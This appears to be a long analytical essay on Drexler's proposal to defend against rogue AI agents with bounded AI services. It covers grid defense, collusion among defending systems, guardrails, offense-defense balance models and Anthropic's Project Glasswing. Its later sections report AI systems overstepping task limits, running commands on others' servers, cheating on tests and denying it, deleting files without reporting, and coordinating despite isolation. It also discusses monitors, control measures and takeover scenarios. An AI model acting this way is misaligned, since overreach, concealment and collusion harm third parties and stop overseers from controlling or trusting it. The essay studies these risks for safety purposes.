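In May 2025, Drexler argued in his newsletter *AI Prospects* that uncertainty about AI development makes it unwise to bet on winning an arms race. He thinks the rough order in which useful capabilities will arrive is much easier to predict, because some depend on others.

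Drexler expects provably secure software first, since AI is already improving quickly at writing programs and proving theorems. Structured transparency, which reveals agreed facts to agreed parties and keeps the rest private, would follow, because both sides have to trust the software that reveals the facts. Enormous productive capacity would take longer, as factories are harder to develop than software or sensors. With such factories, states could design new systems and deploy them quickly and at scale. They would need this ability before they could install overwhelming defenses that other states could verify as purely defensive. Faster AI progress might greatly shorten this sequence, but Drexler doesn't think it would change the order.

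Timing is a problem for Drexler's proposal because the decisive defenses can be built only after everything else is in place. AI services would have to arrive far enough ahead of autonomous agents to complete the whole sequence, and for part of that time the world may be more dangerous than before. A state with vast automated factories could build millions of attack drones before it could convince its neighbors that its interceptors were purely defensive. Drexler's late pivot to defense works only if no war starts and no rogue agent gets loose before then.

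The order does help defenders in one way, because attackers depend on parts of the same sequence. Secure software, the first item, would make it harder for a new rogue agent to steal money and computers. An agent that wanted a million drones would also need factories, and might have to wait as long for them as the defenders did. An engineered virus doesn't require such factories, so an attacker could be ready to release one long before the defenders had finished building their defenses.

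## Whether defense can be done without agents

Even if superintelligent-level services arrive in time, defenders might find that they can't stop a rogue agent without building a unified agent themselves, the kind of system they were trying to contain. This would undermine Drexler's proposal, though he doesn't object to using agents in the ordinary sense, such as a program that steers an interceptor.

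### Six tasks in defending a power grid

Suppose an intruder gets into an electricity company's control network and takes over one of the company's 200 remotely operated substations every five seconds. It will have all of them in about 17 minutes. Defending the grid involves at least six tasks, and some are much easier than others to limit in scope, time and resources.

| Task | What the service delivers | Time available | What strains the limits |
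|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A safer control network | Months or years | Very little |
| Detection | A warning that someone has broken in | Seconds | The work never ends |
| Attribution | A likely culprit, with evidence | Days | Evidence may be in other people's networks |
| Planning | A set of possible responses | Months, before any attack | The attacker may do something unforeseen |
| Fast response | Substations the intruder can't reach | Seconds | Nobody has time to approve each action |
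| Recovery | A working grid | Days or weeks | The service needs access to almost everything |

In Drexler's account of design, some systems generate designs, others screen and compare them, and developers upgrade each system as they gain experience. No component has the job of improving itself or of bringing about some overall state of the world.

Detection is continuous, but the company can divide it into short jobs. Each copy of the service could read one minute of network traffic, return a score and stop. Because an intruder who made one small change a week would look innocent in any single minute, the service also needs a record of earlier activity. The company could keep that record outside the AI system, in a log that people can read.

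Attribution can wait, because the company can shut the intruder out without knowing who sent it. A service told to find the culprit by any means might break into other networks to look for evidence, so its scope needs a firm limit. Recovery is slow enough for engineers to approve each stage, which partly makes up for the broad access it requires.

Fast response is the hardest task to arrange. The company might let a service cut the communications links between up to 40 substations and the control network for up to an hour. The substations would keep delivering power under their local controls, and crews would drive out to operate them by hand. This task has clear limits, but someone has to choose them before the attack.

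### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler expects competition to push people into handing tactical decisions to AI systems, because a computer's speed can be decisive there. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategy, where quality usually matters more than speed. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, so people would lose little by making the choice themselves. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for very fast strikes.

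Some emergencies might require a completely new strategy within seconds. Drexler thinks these would be rare in a world that had already made good use of superintelligent-level advice. In such an emergency, a leader could quickly look over a list of good options and choose by instinct, or could have approved in advance a strategy that allowed great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

The flexibility can undo the limits. A human could approve the strategy "Do whatever is necessary to keep the lights on", which is an open-ended goal. A choice made on instinct is also a weak safeguard. A night manager with ten seconds to pick from a menu depends heavily on the person or AI system that wrote it. Drexler wants advisory systems to present the costs, benefits and risks of each option without steering people toward one, but the manager would have no time to check whether they had done so.

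### Open agencies

Drexler's open agency model applies the same division of labor to whole projects. Some AI systems propose plans and others criticize them. People use the criticism to choose a plan. Specialized systems then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, and separate systems monitor the results. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler compares this arrangement to human organizations, which already accomplish things no individual could.

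The electricity company might ask several systems for plans to contain an intruder. One plan might cut off a substation that a hospital relies on, and a critic would point this out. Another might be so badly explained that nobody could tell what it would do, which Drexler considers a good reason to reject it. The company would discard most of the plans, and its managers would choose among the rest. If monitoring systems later showed that the chosen plan was going wrong, the managers could revise it.

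Drexler's model separates roles, though one large AI model could fill all of them. He designed it mainly for projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which take much longer than 17 minutes. He makes an exception for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving a car, where he thinks a single agent may be both efficient and unproblematic. The company's fast-response service could therefore be a single agent, working within limits set by the slower parts of the agency.

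### An attacker that acts faster

In the 2023 discussion of Drexler's reassessment, one reader objected that an open agency would be too slow. Military writers often describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation again before its opponent has responded to the last change. A unified agent can keep the whole situation in view and act on it at once, while an agency has to pass plans and objections between its parts. The reader also expected people to build unified agents because they would be so useful for making money and fighting wars, and concluded that the world would need aligned "guardian" agents as fast as the rogue ones.

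The delay could be serious. Suppose the company's agency takes 20 seconds to propose a response and 30 to criticize it, the night manager takes five minutes to choose, and carrying out the choice takes another 10 seconds. By then six minutes have passed and the intruder has 72 substations.

But the company can propose, criticize and choose its response months earlier. If detection then takes five seconds and cutting the links another five, the intruder gets only about two substations. Protective relays in power grids already work this way. They disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, using settings that engineers chose long before.

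Advance authorization works best for actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. If the service checks all 200 substations every five seconds, it makes about 3.5 million checks a day. Even one false alarm per million checks would mean three or four needless disconnections a day. The company can tolerate that if each one means a long drive for a crew, but not if each one blacks out a town. An intruder could also set off the response deliberately, so if the service defended the grid by switching off the power, an intruder could cause a blackout merely by imitating an attack.

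Competition between states might also put pressure on the limits. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that engineers would reject a self-modifying system for controlling weapons, because the system in use might no longer match the one they had tested. That is a good argument against self-modification, but a fixed system can also have too much authority. The reply to the participant, framed as a military planner's reasoning, was that if a rival automated slightly more of its forces, the planner's side would have to be able to automate at least as much. Two states that reasoned this way could end up automating everything, which would be a security dilemma over the speed of decisions.

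Defenders have a good reason to automate their actions when speed matters, but not to give the automation open-ended goals. Coordination is harder to authorize in advance. If the intruder also attacked the gas network, a service protecting the pipelines might shut down a compressor that the power stations needed. A coordinating service could prevent this, but it would need authority over both industries. The company and its neighbors could limit that authority to an hour but would have trouble limiting its scope.

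### An attacker that adapts

Advance authorization also depends on the defenders knowing roughly what an attack will look like. After losing access to a few substations, the intruder might turn to the software that schedules repair crews, where the response service has no authority. The company must then either let the intruder through or widen the service's limits. If it widens them every time the intruder changes methods, a bounded task can become open-ended, and the service will eventually have permission to do almost anything.

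Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that fixed defenses will not be enough against such opponents. They imagine a criminal who uses AI agents with their safeguards removed to attack thousands of targets, cheaply enough to make a profit even if most attempts fail. So they want defenders to train their own attacking agents and learn from them how attacks will unfold.

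At the time, most hacking agents followed workflows that people had written, and they didn't improve with experience. Zhuo and colleagues propose training them by trial and error in cyber ranges, which are realistic replicas of computer networks. Ranges suit this training because it is easy to check whether an attack succeeded.

The safeguards in the paper make its agents look a lot like services, even though this may sound like a case for agents over services. The attacking agents would stay inside ranges cut off from the public internet, with a log of everything they did. Their developers would grade each version by ability and use the grade to decide where it could run. The attacking agents' discoveries would go into separate defensive agents, which could find and repair weaknesses but not attack. For example, an attacking agent might spend a night attacking a copy of the electricity company's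 network, and in the morning the engineers would have a list of weaknesses, with a repair and a test for each. Drexler's red and blue teams would do much the same work.

This arrangement handles attackers who adapt between attacks better than those who adapt during one. An intruder that invents a new method at 2:20 will face defensive agents whose training ended last week. The company could narrow this gap by running the range continuously, and each job would still be bounded. Whether the whole system is bounded, however, depends on who orders the next job. If people order the jobs, or the jobs follow a fixed schedule, the company has a set of services. If a program may order any job that would help keep the grid safe, the whole system has an open-ended goal even though none of its parts does.

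Zhuo and colleagues concede that it would be hard to ensure that only responsible people used expert hacking agents. They also warn that agents may exploit flaws in a test environment instead of solving the task, which would be a problem if they did the same on a real power grid.

### Whether the defending systems could collude

If the company's own AI systems have hidden aims, they are a danger in addition to any intruder. A planning system could propose a response with a hidden weakness, and the critics could conceal it. Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent this kind of collusion, even among superintelligent-level systems that nobody trusts individually.

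Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and don't need every system to take part. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed objectives, giving each only the information it needs, and starting each job with no memory of the last. One honest critic would then be enough to expose a bad plan. In his 2025 version of the argument, he adds that developers should restrict communication between the systems.

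The benefit depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each of five critics has a 1 in 5 chance of hiding a flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five hide it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance is still 1 in 5. Developers can make copies differ through further training and instructions, but it is hard to know whether this removes a fault they all inherited.

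Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected Drexler's argument in an online exchange. He said that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it was hubris to think people could prevent it. The systems might not even need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate if it expected them to. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, not generic remarks about smart entities. He had also argued in his report that systems this clever would foresee the adversarial judges among them and recognize that deception was risky.

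Neither of them can settle the question by reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep weaker AI systems from cooperating, but doubted that those weaker systems could protect the world from stronger ones. He also thought it safer to build one system that thinks only about engineering than several that must think about one another's deceptions. Defenders can follow that advice only in part, because a service that looks for intruders has to understand deception.

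*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another coordinated their efforts in July 2026. The agents were working on the same benchmark, and Drexler lists shared objectives among the conditions that favor collusion, so this doesn't refute him. But defenders can't assume that isolation will work.

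Some of Drexler's precautions also make defense harder. Systems with no memory will miss slow intrusions unless they can consult a log, and systems that can barely communicate will struggle to coordinate against fast intrusions. His safeguards are most useful in design and planning, where a single objection can stop a bad plan before anyone acts on it. They help less with fast response, because one treacherous system in control of the substations could do great damage without help from other systems.

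### A guardrail that doesn't act

Another way to check a defensive agent is to have a system with no goals of its own judge each action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Developers would train the system to explain the world, including how agents behave, rather than to change it. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. When the estimate was uncertain, it would apply a stricter limit.

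In the grid attack, waiting can also cause harm. Suppose cutting a link carries a 2% chance of a serious outage and leaving it open carries a 30% chance. A guardrail that blocked every action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would block the cut, even though it is the safer choice. Bengio and colleagues let people set the acceptable level of risk, and those people could tell the system to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting. The system would then also have to predict what the intruder would do next.

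A fast-moving intruder would also leave the guardrail less time to compute its answers. Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network's immediate answers to be less coherent and easier to manipulate than answers it has had time to work out. They suggest giving the system extra computing time for explanations and arguments, partly to defend against people who try to fool it.

The Scientist AI paper also accepts that a system that only answers questions can influence the world through the people who use the answers. To keep hidden goals from developing, it proposes training the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on real-world results, and giving it no lasting memory. The system could also be asked to predict events in an imagined world where it didn't exist. But the paper warns that asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of an agent, so Scientist AI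 looks better suited to checking the company's responses than to inventing them. It also can't restrain the intruder, whose owner, if any, has no reason to install a guardrail.

### Whether AI systems stay within their tasks

All of these arrangements depend on systems keeping to their bounded tasks, or on something stopping them when they don't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exceeded their tasks on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that one model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide.

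Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, but it stopped using live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. Its assessment found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. They did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal the evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. So the models went beyond the bounds of the task in their methods but not in their goals. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

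This counts against the claim that bounded tasks are safe, because a system can cause harm outside its task even if its only goal is to finish that task. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a defender's red team would tell it to carry one out.

Other tests found that overstepping is common but varies greatly between models. Britain's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or broke the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the institute tested on hacking tasks cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked. Defenders therefore can't rely on asking a system whether it followed its instructions.

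In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

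The best result suggests that developers can make overstepping rare, but a defense service would do many jobs. If a model has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each job, independently of the others, it has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 jobs. The rate on real defensive work could be higher or lower, because Gray Swan didn't test agents during an attack.

People can catch much of this behavior if they look for it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all. Monitoring is therefore useful in design and planning, where somebody can read the log before anyone uses the result. During the attack on the grid, however, the damage could be done before anyone opened the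 log, so the company would have to build the limits into its equipment. For example, it could give the response service a key that can cut a communications link but can't switch off the power.

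## The balance between offense and defense

Services that stay within their limits could still lose to a rogue agent if attack is cheap enough compared with defense. The offense-defense balance is the ratio of what a defender must spend to stop an attack to what the attacker spends. For example, if a burglar with $100 worth of tools can break through any door that costs less than $1,000, a homeowner must spend ten dollars for every dollar the burglar spends.

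Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, invert the ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extend the idea to attacks that can partly succeed. They choose a level of success, such as a blackout in half a city, and find the smallest attack that would achieve it on average. They then divide the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a higher number favors the attacker. The result depends on what the attacker wants, because a burglar who only wants to break a window needs just a brick, even if the house has a strong door.

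### What the balance leaves out

The balance between offense and defense is separate from who is richer and who moves first. A wealthy homeowner can protect his house by buying the $1,000 door, even though the burglar gets ten times as much for his money. The burglar would have the advantage of moving first if he came the night before the door arrived. Before the First World War, European leaders believed that whoever mobilized first could win quickly, which gave each side a reason to hurry in a crisis, but trenches and machine guns prevented a quick victory.

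The balance also doesn't measure whether other people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The homeowner's neighbors have nothing to fear from a steel door, but they might worry if she bought a shotgun. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on both the balance and whether others can make this distinction.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
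|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races, and strong reasons to strike first | States alarm one another, but most can stay safe |
| **Defensive weapons are recognizable** | States can arm without alarming others, but protection is expensive | The safest case |

Jervis's rough test for a defensive weapon was whether it could keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Fortresses pass, and so does a railroad gauge that a neighbor's trains can't use. But a weapon that passes the test can still help an aggressor. In the 1930s, Germany's western forts made it harder for France to aid Germany's eastern neighbors. In 1973, Egypt used antiaircraft missiles to protect its army while it attacked Israel.

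Drexler's proposal seems best suited to a world in which attacking takes fewer resources than defending, but states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defenders could then compensate by building many defensive weapons, and other states would have little reason to object. Scholars disagree about whether this would reassure anyone. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that defensive realists think states may be able to judge a rival's intentions from the forces it builds, while offensive realists expect aggressors to disguise their aims.

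Jervis also noticed a problem with defending against nuclear weapons. If two governments keep the peace because each could destroy the other's cities, a shield over one side's cities would free that side to attack. A state that shielded itself with AI-designed interceptors could therefore look extremely aggressive, even if the interceptors couldn't cross the border. To avoid this, nuclear rivals would probably have to build such shields at about the same pace.

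### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The burglar's advantage stays at ten to one no matter how much he and the homeowner spend. In many real conflicts, the ratio changes with how much the two sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of software flaws to show how this happens.

Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately and find them at random, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The number of flaws that only the attackers know about is, on average,

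A × (100 − D) / 100

where A is the number the attackers find and D is the number the defenders find. If both sides search equally hard, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | About 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws in a system, the attackers benefit at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side has found half of the flaws, further effort by both helps the defenders, because fewer and fewer flaws remain that they haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

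They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can break through a thinly held front by concentrating its troops at one point, but a large enough defending army can hold every point strongly. In 1940 Germany got around the Maginot Line, the French forts along part of the eastern border, because France had not extended it along the Belgian border. Cost was probably one reason, so France might have done better if both countries had had twice as much to spend.

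The pattern appears when attackers have a limited number of places to strike, defenders can eventually cover them all, and full coverage is enough to defeat an attack at any one place. Full coverage is then worth far more than half coverage. If a defender has found 50 of 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that works. The ratio of flaws the defender has found to flaws the attacker must find is 25 to 1. If the defender has found 99, the attacker must find all 100, and the ratio drops to about 1 to 1.

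The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers add them with every update, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. On the other hand, if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

Missile defense probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the defenders fire one at each missile. On average, two missiles out of 10 will get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Equal growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because too many interceptors in the sky would get in one another's way.

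But the defenders could fire more than one interceptor at each missile. If they fire five, and each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others, then on average 1,000 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.3, of 1,000 missiles get through. So a defense that gets worse as both sides grow equally can still work very well for a side that grows much more than its opponent.

### Outspending the attacker

Drexler makes this kind of argument in a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He considers the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy weapons on roughly the same scale. He expects AI-driven production to allow enormous differences in scale. Defenders could then win even with technologies that favor attack, as the wealthy homeowner does.

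Suppose that defense takes ten times as many resources as attack, that a rogue agent controls 0.1% of the world's resources, and that the defenders devote 20% to stopping it. The defenders need ten times the agent's resources, or 1% of the world's total, so they have 20 times what they need to stop the agent.

Now suppose that the agent could send everything it has against any one of 50 cities, and the defenders don't know which. If each city needs its own full defense, with 10 times the agent's resources, the defenders need 50 × 10 = 500 times as much as the agent has, or half of the world's total. With only 200 times as much, they could protect 20 cities, leaving 30 exposed.

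Shared defenses would reduce the requirement. One team can write a software repair that every city installs, and one surveillance system can watch for the agent's purchases before it chooses a target. If a fraction s of each city's defense can serve all the cities at once, the defenders need

10 × (s + 50 × (1 − s))

times the agent's resources.

| Situation | Advantage needed | Share of the world's resources needed | Can 20% hold? |
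|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 10 times | 1% | Yes |
| 50 targets, nothing shared | 500 times | 50% | No |
| 50 targets, 90% shared | 59 times | 5.9% | Yes |

The defense holds if the cities can share a little over 61% of it. But an agent that could defeat the shared part would weaken all 50 cities at once. Interceptors that move between cities count as shared only if they can arrive in time.

The figure of 20% is generous, because governments now spend a few percent of world output on their armed forces, and much of that pays for weapons aimed at one another. The agent's share could also grow. With a single target, the defenders' margin of 20 would disappear after the agent's resources doubled a little more than four times, which would take under five months if they doubled every month. Drexler's defenders therefore have to outbuild the agent and also use their surveillance to keep it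 small.

### Byrnes's case against relying on good AGIs

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes doubts that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He also thinks a successful defense might have to prevent anyone from building a bad AGI. He doesn't expect better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

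Byrnes's worry that attack takes fewer resources than defense is a serious problem for Drexler wherever defenders can't share their defenses. If they can share them, a large enough advantage in resources solves the problem, but the agent can also take resources from the defenders. In the example with one target, suppose it steals 1% of the world's resources from them. Its share rises from 0.1% to 1.1% and theirs falls from 20% to 19%, so they have only about 17 times as much as it does. If it steals 2%, they have less than nine times as much, and the defense fails.

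In another essay, quoted in a comment by the reader Max Ra, Byrnes lists the advantages of out-of-control AGIs, starting with this kind of theft. They could also lie to people and institutions, start wars or cause blackouts, and they could act without first getting many different people to agree. Defenders who obey the law can do few of these things. A security company can usually work only on its clients' computers, and the police can usually act only in their own country. If an agent found a legal route to power, the police might have no grounds to stop it.

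Drexler could answer part of this objection by proposing that governments change the law in advance. If they had already limited how many drone motors anyone could buy without an inspection, defenders wouldn't have to prove that a particular buyer was plotting anything. But legislators would have to pass the law before they had seen the danger. Lawful defenders can also order equipment openly, ask banks to freeze accounts and warn the public, while an agent in hiding has to be careful about doing any of these things.

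AI services would require somewhat less trust than a guardian AGI, because people wouldn't have to put an AI in command. However, they would still have to let somebody watch factories and seize equipment. A government that trusted its own AI services completely might not trust a neighboring government that also used them.

Byrnes sees only extreme ways out. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, use friendly AGIs that they could not correct or switch off, or build a massive defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively and partly because mistakes could be disastrous.

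The last of these options looks a lot like Drexler's proposal, except that people would adopt it only after a disaster persuaded them. So Byrnes and Drexler may disagree less about what a sufficient defense would look like than about whether people would build one in time. Drexler does little in section 32 to answer this doubt.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

These calculations assume that the defenders know what they are defending against. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, although its designers had allowed for much stronger winds. They had calculated how hard the wind would push on the bridge but hadn't realized that it could also make the deck twist until it broke.

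The model of software flaws gives a rough idea of how much a red team could miss. Suppose there are 100 possible ways to devastate a country and the red team has found 95. If a rogue agent thinks of 20 at random, on average one of them will be new to the defenders. That average would be lower if the agent's ideas resembled the red team's, which is likely if both come from similar AI models, and higher if the agent were more inventive than the red team.

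The list may not even be fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that technology sometimes creates a new form of conflict with its own balance between offense and defense, as computers did with cyberattacks. A red team in 1900 could not have listed computer viruses. This is why Drexler wants the teams to explore almost everything that anyone could ever build, but they would have no simple way to know when they had finished.

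If two red teams worked separately, defenders could at least estimate how many attacks both had missed. Suppose one team finds 80 attacks and the other finds 90, with 72 in common. The second team has found 90% of the first team's attacks. If it has also found 90% of all possible attacks, there are 100 in total. Between them the teams have found 98, so two remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

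The estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently. Two teams that used copies of one AI model would probably share its blind spots. They would find mostly the same attacks, and the large overlap would suggest that few attacks remained undiscovered. The defenders would therefore need red teams with different training and methods, perhaps including some from rival countries.

Some protections work even against an attack that nobody foresaw. Any weapon takes materials, energy and time to build, so limiting what an untrustworthy actor can acquire would restrict many unknown weapons as well as known ones. These limits would fail if the actor could build a weapon from something the defenders had no reason to restrict, such as cement or animal feed. Stockpiles of food and spare power station parts help people recover from almost any disaster.

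Drexler doesn't put a number on his "ample margin of safety". Even the margin of 20 in the single-target example would shrink to about 1.1 if the defenders had underestimated both the agent's resources and the resources defense requires relative to offense by a factor of three each, and the agent had two targets that each needed a separate defense. Together, these errors would multiply the requirement by 18.

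For known attacks, an ample margin has to be larger than all the plausible errors multiplied together. For unknown attacks, such a margin means little because the defenders may have nothing that works. They would need enough spare capacity to survive the first attack and produce a defense before the second. This is much weaker protection, and it doesn't help if the first attack is decisive.

### Many attackers and many defenders

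If powerful AI spreads widely, the defenders may face more than one rogue agent. Ten agents that each controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and worked together would reduce the defenders' advantage from 200-fold to 20-fold. Large numbers of agents would be dangerous even if they never cooperated. If each attempt to take over had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The defenders could lower that chance by learning from each failed attempt.

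In 2025, some writers on AI risk recommended several layers of imperfect defense. If an attacker has to get past three layers and each independently stops 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 will succeed. But this works only when the attacker must get past every layer. Excellent computer security won't stop an engineered disease, so if winning in any one domain is enough to take over the world, the defenders have to succeed in all of them.

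The same writers concluded that the overall balance was uncertain, and that a world with many AIs might be in danger even if developers had learned to make every AI obey its owner, because some owners might want their AIs to take over. For computer security alone, the Center for a New American Security's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that some tools will favor attackers and others defenders, and that people can influence the balance through their decisions about AI development.

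Defenders will probably also be very unequal. The essay *the dual use gap* points out that when people say AI will defend "us", they may be thinking of the richest and most competent institutions, while small teams and ordinary people with old phones may get much less protection. An attacker can use one method against thousands of weak targets, but a defense has to work on each target's particular equipment. The 50 cities example had the same problem, but here there are far more targets, and many can't pay for their own protection. Wealthy defenders have a selfish reason to help them, because a rogue agent could use what it steals from poorly protected targets to attack wealthy ones.

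Defenders can also pool their resources. Suppose 20 states each control 1% of the world's resources. Each has only ten times as much as an agent with 0.1%, barely enough to protect a single target. If all 20 combined their resources in one shared defense, they would have 200 times as much as the agent. In 2026 some writers on AI argued that coalitions of people and AIs could become strong enough that even a very powerful AI would gain more by joining than by attacking. They accepted that this would fail if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, and that people might have few options if attack were much easier than defense. A reader replied, citing Drexler, that a coalition whose members could prove their weapons were purely defensive might still build enough of them to overcome an attacker's advantage.

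The coalition would have to survive while it built these defenses. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little spending on arms. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. The worst case is in between, where states need heavy armaments to deter attacks and any wars are large. If the model holds for AI weapons, states that moved gradually from a large advantage for attack to a large advantage for defense would pass through this worst case.

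## Computer security as the first test

Computer security is the one domain where people have tried something like Drexler's proposal. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave it first to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic mainly had criminals and hostile governments in mind, but a rogue agent that wanted to steal money or computers would probably look for the same vulnerabilities.

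### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely.

A flaw is a mistake in a program, and an exploit is a working way to use that mistake to break in. Exploits worried the company most, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine the exploits into a complete attack. Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by itself, work that would take professionals days.

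Eleven partners received the model at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The first discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

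Anthropic reported in its first update that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. In June the company added about 150 organizations, many in industries such as power, water and health care (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The count for April to July was at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

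The partners' exclusive access to this class of model lasted 63 days. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass most requests about hacking to a weaker model. It gave Glasswing partners the same model without those safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. So the partners kept an advantage over the public as long as the safeguards worked. Their advantage over users of other companies' models was less certain, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to an early version of Mythos Preview.

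Defenders who depend on somebody else's model can also lose access to it. Later in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the partners went without Mythos 5 until Anthropic restored access.

### How much of the gain came from the model

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low estimate put the model ahead of the trend.

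The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had given the partners a lot of free computing as well as a new model, so the increase doesn't show how good the model was at finding flaws. One startup claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

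Firefox gives a better idea of how much the model and the software around it each contributed. Its developers fixed 25 security flaws in January and 423 in April. According to a rough breakdown in 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, new search software and an older Claude model had already raised the monthly figure to about 65 before Mythos Preview arrived. Both the software and the model seem to have made a large difference.

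Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. However, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was using several models, although the rate fell once the company adapted them to its own systems.

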